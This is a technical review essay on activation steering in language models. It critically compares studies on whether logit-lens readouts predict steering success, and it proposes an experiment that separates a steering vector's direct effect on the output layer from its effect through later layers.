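Sparse autoencoders offer thousands of ready-made directions, so a way to predict which ones steer would be valuable. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, applied the logit lens to each feature's direction and listed its 20 highest-scoring tokens. They then amplified the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the model's output favoured those tokens. If $p$ is the probability of the best-placed token on the list, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the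 size of the vocabulary, the feature's output score is approximately

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features from the first half of the layers mostly had output scores near zero, and high scores appeared in the last third. A feature could have a clear list of top tokens and still score low. One feature at layer 8 had variants of "Primary" at the top of its list but scored 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered hard with it, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read the word "primary". A direct effect on the logits would have promoted "Primary" itself, so the later layers must have turned the feature into a prediction of what comes next. A feature at layer 22, with "hair" at the top of its list, scored 0.81, and steering with it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

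Selecting features by this score improved steering. A 20-token continuation contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the features that scored at least 0.9. This comparison is partly circular, because the score and the test are both based on the same tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because it uses a judge model. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, Arad and colleagues raised the autoencoder's AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 by keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. LoRA scored 0.602. At layer 31, the autoencoder's AxBench score rose from 0.387 to 0.470.

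They report a two- to threefold gain over the autoencoder scores originally published with AxBench, which are lower than those of their own unfiltered features. Over their unfiltered features, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Since AxBench ties each concept to one feature, discarding features also seems to discard concepts, and the remaining concepts may be easier to steer than the full set of 500 that the competing methods had to handle.

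The output score also depends on more than the unembedding, because computing it requires a run through the later layers. It amounts to a very short steering trial. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering in three models when features are chosen by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which suggests that agreement with the feature's token list may not be the most useful part of the score.

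### Vectors that perform a task

A function vector promotes different words in different prompts, unlike a vector that always promotes "Paris" or "hair". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. They found a small set of attention heads whose outputs contributed most to the right answer, and added up those heads' average outputs. In GPT-J, adding the resulting vector about a third of the way through the layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, on prompts without examples.

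Todd and colleagues found that the effect dropped sharply when they added the vector at late layers. They added the same vector at each layer they tested, whereas Turner and colleagues extracted a new wedding vector at each depth. The drop is therefore good evidence that the effect depends on the layers after the one where the vector is added.

Todd and colleagues also applied the readout to the vectors and found that the top tokens were often among the task's possible answers. But when they built a new vector only to favour the same top tokens, it did not reproduce the original's effect. *AlgoTrace* (2025) describes a similar test on vectors for reasoning steps, matching each vector's top 100 tokens. One rebuilt vector seemed to retain the original's effect, but the vectors usually carried something that their top tokens did not capture.

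Nadaf extended this work to 12 tasks, including capitals, plurals, opposites and spelling words backwards, each with eight wordings. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the average state on 15 prompts with five worked examples minus the average on the same prompts without examples. Nadaf tried a range of layers and strengths and kept the best result.

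Nadaf then sorted the 72 combinations of task and model into four groups, according to whether steering exceeded 10 percent accuracy and whether the lens placed the first token of the right answer in its top ten for more than 10 percent of prompts at any layer.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Steering could produce some answers that the lens could not read, the reverse of what Nadaf had expected. The most striking case is capitals in the base Llama model. A vector added at layer 4 gave 88.0 percent accuracy with the best wording and 66.5 percent on average, while the lens reading never exceeded 5.6 percent.

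The counts are less firm than they look. By Nadaf's definition, steering works if accuracy averaged over the eight wordings exceeds 10 percent, but the published counts fit the best wording instead. Naming an object's category counts as steerable in base Llama, for example, although its average accuracy was 8.5 percent. Applying the definition to the published averages gives 53 combinations where both succeed, 8 that are only readable, 9 that are only steerable and 2 that are neither. The imbalance almost disappears. (Three of the eight readable cases are a sentiment task, for which Nadaf used an easier test of readability.)

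Nadaf counts 10 cases as steerable but not readable in the main comparison and 14 in a later check. The sentiment task probably accounts for the difference. It counts as readable in the main comparison because of the easier test, but Nadaf lists it as unreadable in the later check.

### What a low reading means

Nadaf took these lens readings from the unsteered model, which need not contain the answer. Without steering, base Llama named the right capital for 8 percent of prompts. Its highest lens reading, 5.6 percent, came from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own output. The gap of 82 points is therefore mostly the difference between the model with and without the vector, and it doesn't show that the answer was hidden while steering produced it.

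Nadaf also ran a fairer test, applying the unembedding to the steered states. In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the reading for object colours from 1.2 to 91.8 percent. In base Llama, the reading for capitals stayed below 8 percent at every layer after the one where the vector was added. Nadaf proposes that Mistral's vectors encode the answer in a form that the unembedding can decode, while Llama's and Gemma's redirect later computation without making the answer decodable in this way.

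That can't be the whole explanation, because successful steering has to be visible at the last layer. Nadaf always decoded the most probable token, so whenever the steered answer begins with "Paris", the lens must rank "Paris" first at that layer. The lens reading was below 8 percent while accuracy was as high as 88 percent, so the two must have measured different things.

One difference is that steering counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens checked only the first. An answer like "the city of Paris" could therefore pass the steering test but fail the lens test. But this would have to happen on almost every successful prompt to explain the whole gap, even after "The capital of France is". That seems unlikely, because the vector comes from examples that put the capital immediately after those words.

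Another possible cause is the choice of token. A vocabulary often contains both "Paris" and "Paris" with a space in front. Nadaf considered both versions and used whichever gave a valid token, but this rule doesn't determine which to use when both are valid. For the task of naming a word's first letter, Nadaf used the letter without a space, although a model continuing "The first letter of apple is" would normally produce the letter with a space in front.

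This could contribute to the contrast between model families. Billa had to correct the token matching for digits in Mistral because its tokenizer adds a space marker by itself. If it also added one to Nadaf's answers, the lens analysis would have checked for the right token in Mistral but sometimes for the wrong one in Llama and Gemma. It would still have found many answers in those two, because the versions of a word with and without a leading space can both appear among the top ten tokens. Recording the ranks of both versions after steering would test this conjecture.

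The scoring of the first-letter task is also a problem. This task supplies three of the ten cases and the largest gap, 96.0 percent for steering against 4.7 percent for the lens in instruction-tuned Llama. Steering counted as successful if the letter appeared anywhere in up to three tokens, apparently in upper or lower case, so a model that repeated "apple" would pass. In instruction-tuned Gemma, five worked examples lowered accuracy from 41 to 15 percent. It is hard to believe that examples would hurt so much on such an easy task, which suggests that the scoring doesn't measure it well.

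Even with these readings, the difference between model families is not clear-cut. Across the 12 tasks in base Llama, the largest rise in the lens reading after steering correlated at 0.84 with steering accuracy, so tasks that steered well tended to become more readable, as in Mistral. The near-zero changes that Nadaf emphasises come from tasks selected for their low readings. In instruction-tuned Mistral, the reading for capitals rose by only 7.8 points.

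### Stronger ways to read a state

The logit lens might miss an answer because middle layers store it in a different form from the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses this by learning to transform each layer's state so that the readout gives predictions closer to the model's final ones.

Nadaf trained a restricted correction that could only rescale and shift each coordinate, and it brought one of the 14 cases barely above the threshold. But the training target was the unsteered model's final state. A perfect correction would therefore yield the unsteered output, which names few capitals in base Llama, so we would expect it to fail to find the answer. Nadaf also argues that the failure is more convincing because the correction can't rotate the state, but this restriction makes it less convincing, since a weaker decoder has more ways to miss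 an answer that is present.

Billa trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of web text and found that they reveal answers earlier than the ordinary lens does. For geography at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the correction raised the reading from 26 to 70 percent. But the ordinary lens was a better guide to where to steer. It identified the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five kinds of prompt, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. This is plausible for vectors added near the end, because the model applies its own unembedding matrix to them without a learned correction.

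On geography, selecting a layer with the ordinary lens gave the last one, where steering had only 0.1 percent of its best effect. Readings from that layer are suspect, because the ordinary lens should reproduce the model's own accuracy there, yet in Qwen2.5-1.5B its geography reading was 0.2 percent, against 57.6 percent with the tuned lens. Billa attributes the drop to a normalisation mismatch. This could happen, for example, if the software had already normalised the recorded state and the lens normalised it again. Billa's layer recommendations exclude the last layer.

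Nadaf's strongest decoder was a small two-layer neural network, trained to predict the answer from the unsteered state and tested on words it had not seen. To detect guessing, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers and required the first to beat it by at least 5 percentage points. The first network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf calls the other five invisible to every decoder.

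Three of those five are the colours of objects. There are only about eight colours, so a list of ten guesses can contain nearly all of them whatever the object is. The network trained on shuffled answers scored between 88 and 99 percent, so no decoder could have beaten it by much. The fourth is synonyms, where a test word's synonym would often be missing from the training answers, so the network had little chance to learn it. The same weakness shows up for capitals in base Gemma, where the network found none of the answers and the ordinary lens found 93 percent. In the fifth case, first letters in base Llama, the two networks scored 33 and 31 percent. These results don't rule out hidden answers, but this network's failure is weak evidence for them.

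### What the favoured tokens leave out

Nadaf's other argument is based on the function vectors themselves. If a vector promotes answers directly, the 50 tokens the readout scores highest for it should include correct answers. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of these tokens matched any answer to the task, depending on the model. The highest-scoring tokens for the past-tense vector in base Llama included fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even though steering on that task often exceeded 90 percent accuracy. Only the first-letter vector had recognisable tokens among its highest-scoring ones. These were mostly single characters, but not the right letters.

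This evidence is more convincing than the readings from unsteered states. It makes it unlikely that the vectors work by directly promoting a list of answers. They could still help directly by lowering the logits of tokens that compete with the answer, such as "a" or "the". A list of the tokens a vector promotes most wouldn't show this effect.

Nadaf presents the result as a replication of what Todd and colleagues found, but Todd and colleagues' vectors often favoured meaningful words. The difference may come from how the vectors were built. Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of selected attention heads, whereas Nadaf subtracted whole states, so the resulting vectors also include everything else that worked examples change.

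A vector that decodes to incoherent tokens may also still be connected to words. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) describes passing a function vector, together with some activations from a blank prompt, through the layer after the point of insertion and then the last layer before decoding it. The top five tokens for the opposites task then included "opposite" and "opponent", so a small part of the later computation was enough to bring out words related to the task.

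### Where the studies really conflict

Several differences between the two studies could produce opposite results without any contradiction about how models work.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| States the vector compares | Prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers | Prompts with and without worked examples |
| Word to promote | The same in every prompt | Different for each prompt |
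| Layers where steering worked best | Mostly 22 to 24 of 0 to 25 in Gemma-2-2B | On average about 11 of 32 in base Llama and 21 of 42 in Gemma |
| Strength | Apparently the plain difference | The best of at least eight strengths |
| Success | Rise in the probability of one token | For most tasks, the right answer anywhere in up to five tokens |

Whether the unembedding can predict steering success probably depends most on the kind of vector. A vector that should always promote "Paris" can do so through the unembedding alone, especially when few layers remain, so it makes sense that its projection predicts its success. A vector for capitals has to produce Paris for France and Rome for Italy, which a fixed push on the logits can't do unless the model already ranks each capital near the top, as base Gemma does.

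The results also depend on the prompts and scoring. On geography questions in Llama-3.1-8B, Billa's lens ranked the right answer first for 68 percent of prompts, while Nadaf's placed the right capital in the top ten for at most 5.6 percent. The prompts differ, since Billa's also include the reverse question, "Paris is the capital of", and questions about continents and languages. But a gap this large on related facts is a reason to check the token matching before concluding anything about where the model stores capitals.

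Even with these allowances, Billa's and Nadaf's findings conflict on where to steer. Billa recommends steering at the layer with the highest lens reading and holds that a difference of means has no effect where the lens can't read the concept. Nadaf found that function vectors work best well before the answer becomes readable. For plurals in base Llama, the best layer was 8 on average, but the answers first became readable at layer 24. The median gap across all tasks and models with both measurements was 12 layers. The gap also appears in tasks that the lens eventually reads well, so problems with the unreadable cases can't explain it. Billa's recommendation therefore doesn't work as a general rule for choosing a layer, because it fails on function vectors.

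For sentiment, neither study gives much guidance. Billa's sentiment family required a one-word answer, "positive" or "negative". In Gemma-2-2B, its lens reading peaked at 13 percent and steering raised the target's probability by only 0.02. That result is little evidence of whether a vector could make a whole review more favourable. Nadaf's task was to rewrite a phrase with the opposite sentiment, and average accuracy under steering was between 5 and 20 percent. Billa suggests comparing whole output distributions for properties like sentiment, instead of checking for one right token, but has not tested this.

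## How can the direct route be separated from the route through later layers?

Token-set projection and the logit lens cannot show whether a steering vector acts on the readout directly or through the later layers. To find out, an experimenter has to control which of them receives the vector. One way is to add $\alpha v$ at layer $l$ as usual and subtract it just before the final normalisation. The layers in between still process the steered stream, but the only effect of steering that reaches the readout is the change in those layers' outputs. The opposite test adds $\alpha v$ only just before the final normalisation, so it cannot change any layer's output.

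With $h_L$ for the unsteered final state and $D$ for the change that the later layers make, the three sets of logits are

$$z_{\text{full}} = W_U N(h_L + \alpha v + D),$$
$$z_{\text{later}} = W_U N(h_L + D),$$
$$z_{\text{direct}} = W_U N(h_L + \alpha v).$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves the first formula for standard transformers, in slightly different notation. It puts everything the later layers add into one term, $R(\alpha)$, so $D = R(\alpha) - R(0)$. Leaving out $\alpha v$ or $D$ gives the other two formulas.

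Unlike a projection, this test doesn't need a list of words, so the direct effect can't persist through a synonym missing from the list. It also keeps the vector at its full length while the later layers process it.

### Why the two effects need not add up

Suppose the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "great" and (−1, 0) for "dull", and the final normalisation divides the state by its root mean square. Let $h_L$ be (0, 4), and let $\alpha v$ and $D$ both be (3, 0).

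| Run | Final state before normalisation | Logit of "great" minus logit of "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Vector added only at the end | (3, 4) | 1.70 |
| Vector added, then subtracted | (3, 4) | 1.70 |
| Ordinary steering | (6, 4) | 2.35 |

Each route alone produces 72 percent of the full effect. Together they produce less than the sum of 3.39, because the normalisation divides the longer state by a larger number. The direct route contributes 1.70 when added first and 0.66 when added after the later layers' response, and an experimenter should report both figures. Their average, 1.18, is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect, and under this definition the two routes' contributions add up to the full effect. An experimenter can also hold the normalisation's scale at its value in the steered run, which makes the contributions of $\alpha v$ and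 $D$ additive.

A score that counts words or labels can miss the routes' effects when each route is tested alone. If "dull" starts 2 logits ahead of "great" and each route closes the gap by 1.5, only the two routes together make "great" the most probable word. A benchmark that always takes the most probable word would give each route alone a score of 0 and ordinary steering, which uses both, a score of 100.

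The test can also mislead when later layers erase the vector. Ordinary steering then has no effect, but the run with the subtraction shows a push in the opposite direction. If $D\cdot v/(\alpha\|v\|^2)$ is near −1, the later layers have cancelled the vector along its own direction.

The balance between the routes also depends on steering strength. At extreme strengths the direct route dominates, whatever the balance was at moderate strengths, so the comparison needs to cover a range of strengths.

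### Mediation and path patching

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig et al., 2020) applied it to language models. The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the intermediate variable keeps its old value. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when only the intermediate variable takes its new value. If the cause is the presence of $\alpha v$ and the intermediate variable is what the later layers add, the late addition measures the natural direct effect and the subtraction measures the natural indirect effect.

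What counts as a direct effect depends on the choice of intermediate variable. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) computes direct and indirect effects for each layer, using the layer's activations at one token position as the intermediate variable. Its direct effect therefore includes anything that reaches the output through other positions, even if later layers process it. A large direct effect in this sense doesn't show whether the readout acts on a steering vector itself.

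Path patching, described in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023), changes what one part of a model passes to another while leaving the other paths unchanged. In these terms, the late addition changes only the direct path from the steered layer to the readout, and the subtraction changes every other path.

Other methods break $D$ down further. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, derives what an attention head does with a vector that the experimenter adds at every token. A head outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to, and the weights sum to one. Apart from the scaling in the layer's normalisation, head $h$ therefore adds the same vector wherever it attends:

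$$(v \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}^{h},$$

where $\gamma$ is the list of the normalisation's gains and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the matrix through which the head copies information. So part of $D$ can be nearly constant across prompts. An effect through later layers isn't necessarily sensitive to context.

Sinii and colleagues found a case of this in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which processes the second-to-last of their steering vectors. The layer's feed-forward part alone did not produce the vector's full gain. They recovered the full gain when they also added the vector to the information copied by a single attention head, while changing where any one head attended had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, bypassing attention preserved about 70 percent of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

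*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) proposes a way to find which internal features carry a steering effect. If $s$ is the steering strength, $A$ the activation of a feature and $L$ the logit of the next token, the feature's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{\partial A}{\partial s}.$$

The first factor measures how much the feature affects the prediction, and the second measures how strongly it responds to steering. Either can be large while the other is close to zero, so a feature that responds strongly to steering may barely affect the prediction. The score may fail for a long steering vector because it relies on derivatives, which describe small changes.

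### Fixed text and free generation

In free generation, even the late addition affects what the layers compute, because they process every word it leads the model to choose. This happened with the mathematical answers that began with "To".

An experimenter can prevent this by feeding the same text to every run and comparing next-word probabilities at each position, without letting the model write anything. Then $z_{\text{direct}}$ reflects only the readout. This version also takes little compute, because it needs only one run with steering and one without. To get the other two sets of logits, the experimenter subtracts $\alpha v$ from the steered run's final state and adds it to the unsteered run's, then applies the readout to each.

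Turner and colleagues made a fixed-text measurement of this kind for ordinary steering. They compared the log-probability of each token in 500 web documents, about half a million tokens, with and without a wedding vector in GPT-2-XL. The tokens whose probability rose most on average were mainly about weddings, and those whose probability fell most had no obvious theme. The vector therefore changes predictions even when it cannot influence the preceding text. Either route could produce this change, and Turner and colleagues did not measure how much each contributed.

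The result may depend on which fixed text is used. A hostile review has few positions where a word of praise would fit, so a real effect may be hard to see. In a review that the steered model wrote, the earlier words already make more praise likely. Testing on favourable and hostile human reviews, as well as texts from steered and unsteered runs, would show how much the choice of text matters.

Free generation still needs to be tested because people use steered models to write text. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the final effect depends on early words. Another check is to add the vector only at the end of the network while the model writes the first five tokens, then remove it and let the model continue. If the finished review is as favourable as with steering throughout, the early words were enough to produce the full effect.

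### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on a sentiment vector. Shih and colleagues came closest, with function vectors for tasks such as translation and changing verbs to the past tense.

They added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it after a later one, moving the subtraction steadily later. They built eight vectors for each of two models and kept the seven per model that clearly steered. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector early eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they delayed the subtraction until blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, or blocks 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

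If these vectors worked only by the direct route, subtracting them would have removed the whole effect. Some of it survived, so the later layers must have written part of the effect into the stream before the subtraction. The effect also depended on keeping the vector in the stream for most of the way through the model, so Shih and colleagues found no sign that an early layer quickly turns it into a lasting record of the task. However, comparison vectors started to affect the answers after much earlier subtractions, from blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so some of the surviving effect may be a general disturbance.

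Shih and colleagues also tried the late addition. They scored each run by how much it favoured the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the gain from repeatedly copying in the states from a prompt with correct examples.

| Run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Vector added only after the last block | −0.032 | 0.057 |
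| Vector without its first-order effect on the score | 0.545 | 0.796 |
| Control with the same first-order effect | 0.097 | −0.137 |

The late addition had almost no effect, and both confidence intervals include zero. Shih and colleagues call the whole comparison inconclusive because rounding changed the lengths of their vectors by about one part in 10,000, and they had allowed only one in 100,000. These errors are a reason to be cautious about the two runs in the lower half of the table, which depend on careful matching. They matter less for the late addition, which used the original vector unchanged.

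Translation is also a task where the direct route should fail, since each prompt needs a different word. We therefore cannot assume the result holds for sentiment, where a fixed push towards a few dozen words might work well.

For each prompt, gradients give the direction in which a small change would most favour the right answer. Removing the steering vector's component in that direction, and with it the first-order effect, hardly weakened steering. If this result holds up, gradients do not explain the effects of such long vectors, and an experimenter would have to measure both routes with the vector at full strength. In the NormBank experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, gradients predicted the effects fairly well. The difference may come from the length of the vectors as well as from the task.

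An effect through later layers can still be tied to particular words. When Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, unsteered Qwen and Llama followed the assignment on 93 and 70 percent of the test pairs, respectively. On average, steering worked against the label that the prompt made correct, and part of the effect was tied to the literal label regardless of its assigned meaning.

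### What the vector contains before anyone adds it

How an experimenter builds the vector may affect which route it takes. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared vectors taken from different points in a text. They steered three instruction-tuned models towards 20 targets, including topics such as cats, styles such as heavy use of emoji, refusal and nonsense. They searched the same range of layers and strengths for vectors from each point. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable.

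| Text that supplied the states | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the moment before the model starts to answer, after the prompt specifies the behaviour but before any of it appears. The worst came from texts full of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends on what the model is about to do. To isolate this, they subtract a state recorded on the same closing text without the target, which cancels the shared question and formatting.

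This finding doesn't favour either route. One of the prompts for dogs ends "Before bed, I like to settle down with my", where the next word is almost certainly "dog". A state from that position may contain a general plan to talk about dogs, or little more than a high score for that one word. A single word is a less likely explanation for emoji or refusal, though the opening words of a refusal are also quite predictable. Adding such vectors and then subtracting them before the readout would show how much of their advantage remains when the readout does not receive them.

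In a related test in GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues compared the raw embedding of "Anger", injected at layer 20, with vectors taken after more layers of processing. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the raw embedding is close to the word's unembedding row and makes a good reference for a vector that promotes one word. If the processed vectors worked better, something beyond promoting that one word would have to matter. But the extra processing happens before the injection, so it could just add the directions of "furious" and "rage", which would then affect the readout directly.

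A steering vector may also affect parts of the model's state that serve every task. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in the states a model produces while writing, rather than while reading the prompt. They pooled states from several tasks, including arithmetic and general knowledge, found the main directions of variation, and kept those along which every task's states varied by more than a small threshold. These directions made up only a few percent of the layer's dimensions.

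Removing these directions during writing sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the same number of other directions, or other directions that made up as much of the state, left accuracy near normal. On one arithmetic question, removing the original directions turned the right answer's lead of 1.08 into a deficit of 3.30.

Shao and colleagues found that common steering vectors overlap with this shared subspace. Projecting out the overlap changed the balance between usefulness and robustness in different ways for different tasks, but did not improve steering in general. Because the subspace lies at an internal layer, changes there can reach the output by either route. The subspace is useful here as a control, because if a sentiment vector owes its effect to the shared part, it may be changing how the model makes any choice, not just its choice of favourable words.

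The same work also found that vectors that looked best when tested on the prompt were not always best while the model was writing, and that tests during writing ranked them more reliably. This suggests that a route test should measure the model's states both on the prompt and during writing.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

Separating the routes of a steering vector does not show which route the model uses without steering. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of a related error with subspace patching, which replaces part of a model's state on one text with the corresponding part from another. The patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text.

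Suppose the state is (1, 0) on every positive review and (−1, 0) on every negative one. The first number has no effect on later layers. A nonzero second number would make the model write praise, but that number is always zero on these reviews. Replacing either number in a negative review with its value from a positive one therefore doesn't change the output. Now suppose an experimenter instead patches along the diagonal halfway between the two axes, replacing the negative review's component in that direction with the positive review's. The component changes by $\sqrt{2}$, which moves the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model writes praise. The diagonal seems to control sentiment, although the model did not use it to do so on the unpatched reviews.

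In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would find reasonable, and that their practical examples depended heavily on how they trained and tested their subspaces. The dispute is partly about what counts as inactive. A direction that stays constant across film reviews may vary in letters of complaint, so whether it counts as inactive depends on which texts an experimenter compares.

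For steering, the danger depends on how the vector is built. In the example, the difference of means is (2, 0), which has no component along the inactive direction because the average states do not differ there. A vector trained to change the output could easily acquire such a component, and so could a projected vector. If a word's unembedding row were (1, 1), projecting it out of (2, 0) would leave (1, −1). Adding that vector would change the second number, which no review changes.

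A steering vector can also push activations out of their normal range by being too long. The function vectors of Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to the natural length, they produced less than 2 percent of the reference effect. Copying in the state from a correct prompt at that one layer did no better. In Qwen, other vectors of the same length as the original function vector steered at least as well as it did, while in Llama only the correct vector worked.

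Steering through either route can rely on states that the model never produces on its own. The unembedding normally responds to every direction, including those that never vary in ordinary reviews, so a vector added at a late layer may change the output along a direction in which the model's own states don't vary. A later layer may also respond to a state that it would never otherwise receive. To check for this, one can compare the steered change in the final state, $\alpha v + D$, with the average difference between the final states on real positive and negative reviews. If the two point in very different directions, the test shows what the intervention does but little about how the model normally expresses an opinion.

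### A full test for sentiment

The following proposed protocol combines these methods. It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and steers after layers 8, 16 and 24.

The main steering vector is the difference between the model's mean states on 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews, matched by genre and recorded just before each reviewer's verdict. A second vector uses states averaged over whole reviews, to test whether the route depends on where the states are recorded. The experimenter uses separate prompts to find the highest steering strength that keeps the text coherent, then tests that strength, half of it and a quarter of it.

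Each prompt is run with no steering, with ordinary steering, with the late addition, and with the addition followed by subtraction. A fifth run adds the average of $\alpha v + D$ from other prompts at the very end. If this run matches ordinary steering, adding a fixed vector there is enough to reproduce the effect of steering, even if later layers helped to produce that vector.

**Prompts.** Turner and colleagues had models continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and those reviews are a suitable starting set. The experimenter adds reviews of restaurants and tools, requests for a star rating, and sentences where a favourable opinion requires a negative word, such as the one about the brother who disagrees with the reviewer.

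The score for the first token is the log of the total probability of 40 praise words minus the log of the total probability of 40 critical words. The experimenter chooses one pair of lists by hand and another from word frequencies, and scores star ratings and common opening words separately. The experimenter uses the same measure at every position of the fixed texts. For whole texts, a judge model grades how favourable the review is, before and after the experimenter deletes the praise words, and grades coherence separately.

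As controls, every run is repeated with random vectors of the same length, with a vector from shuffled review labels, and with the component in the shared subspace removed. Holding the normalisation's scale fixed shows how much of each result comes from the length of the state. The software is working correctly only if adding and subtracting the vector at the same point leaves the logits unchanged.

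| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The late addition matches ordinary steering on fixed text and in free generation | The direct route is enough |
| The late addition is weak on most fixed text but matches ordinary steering in free generation | A push on a few early words carries the effect |
| The run with the subtraction matches ordinary steering, and so does the average push at the end | Later layers produce a nearly constant bias on output words |
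| The run with the subtraction matches ordinary steering, but the average push does not | Later layers adapt the effect to the context |
| Both routes are weak alone but strong together | The routes combine, or the score has a threshold |

The fourth outcome would be the best evidence that steering changes later computation in a way that depends on the text. It would support a claim about the reviewer's opinion only if the same vector also passed the test with the brother's opinion.
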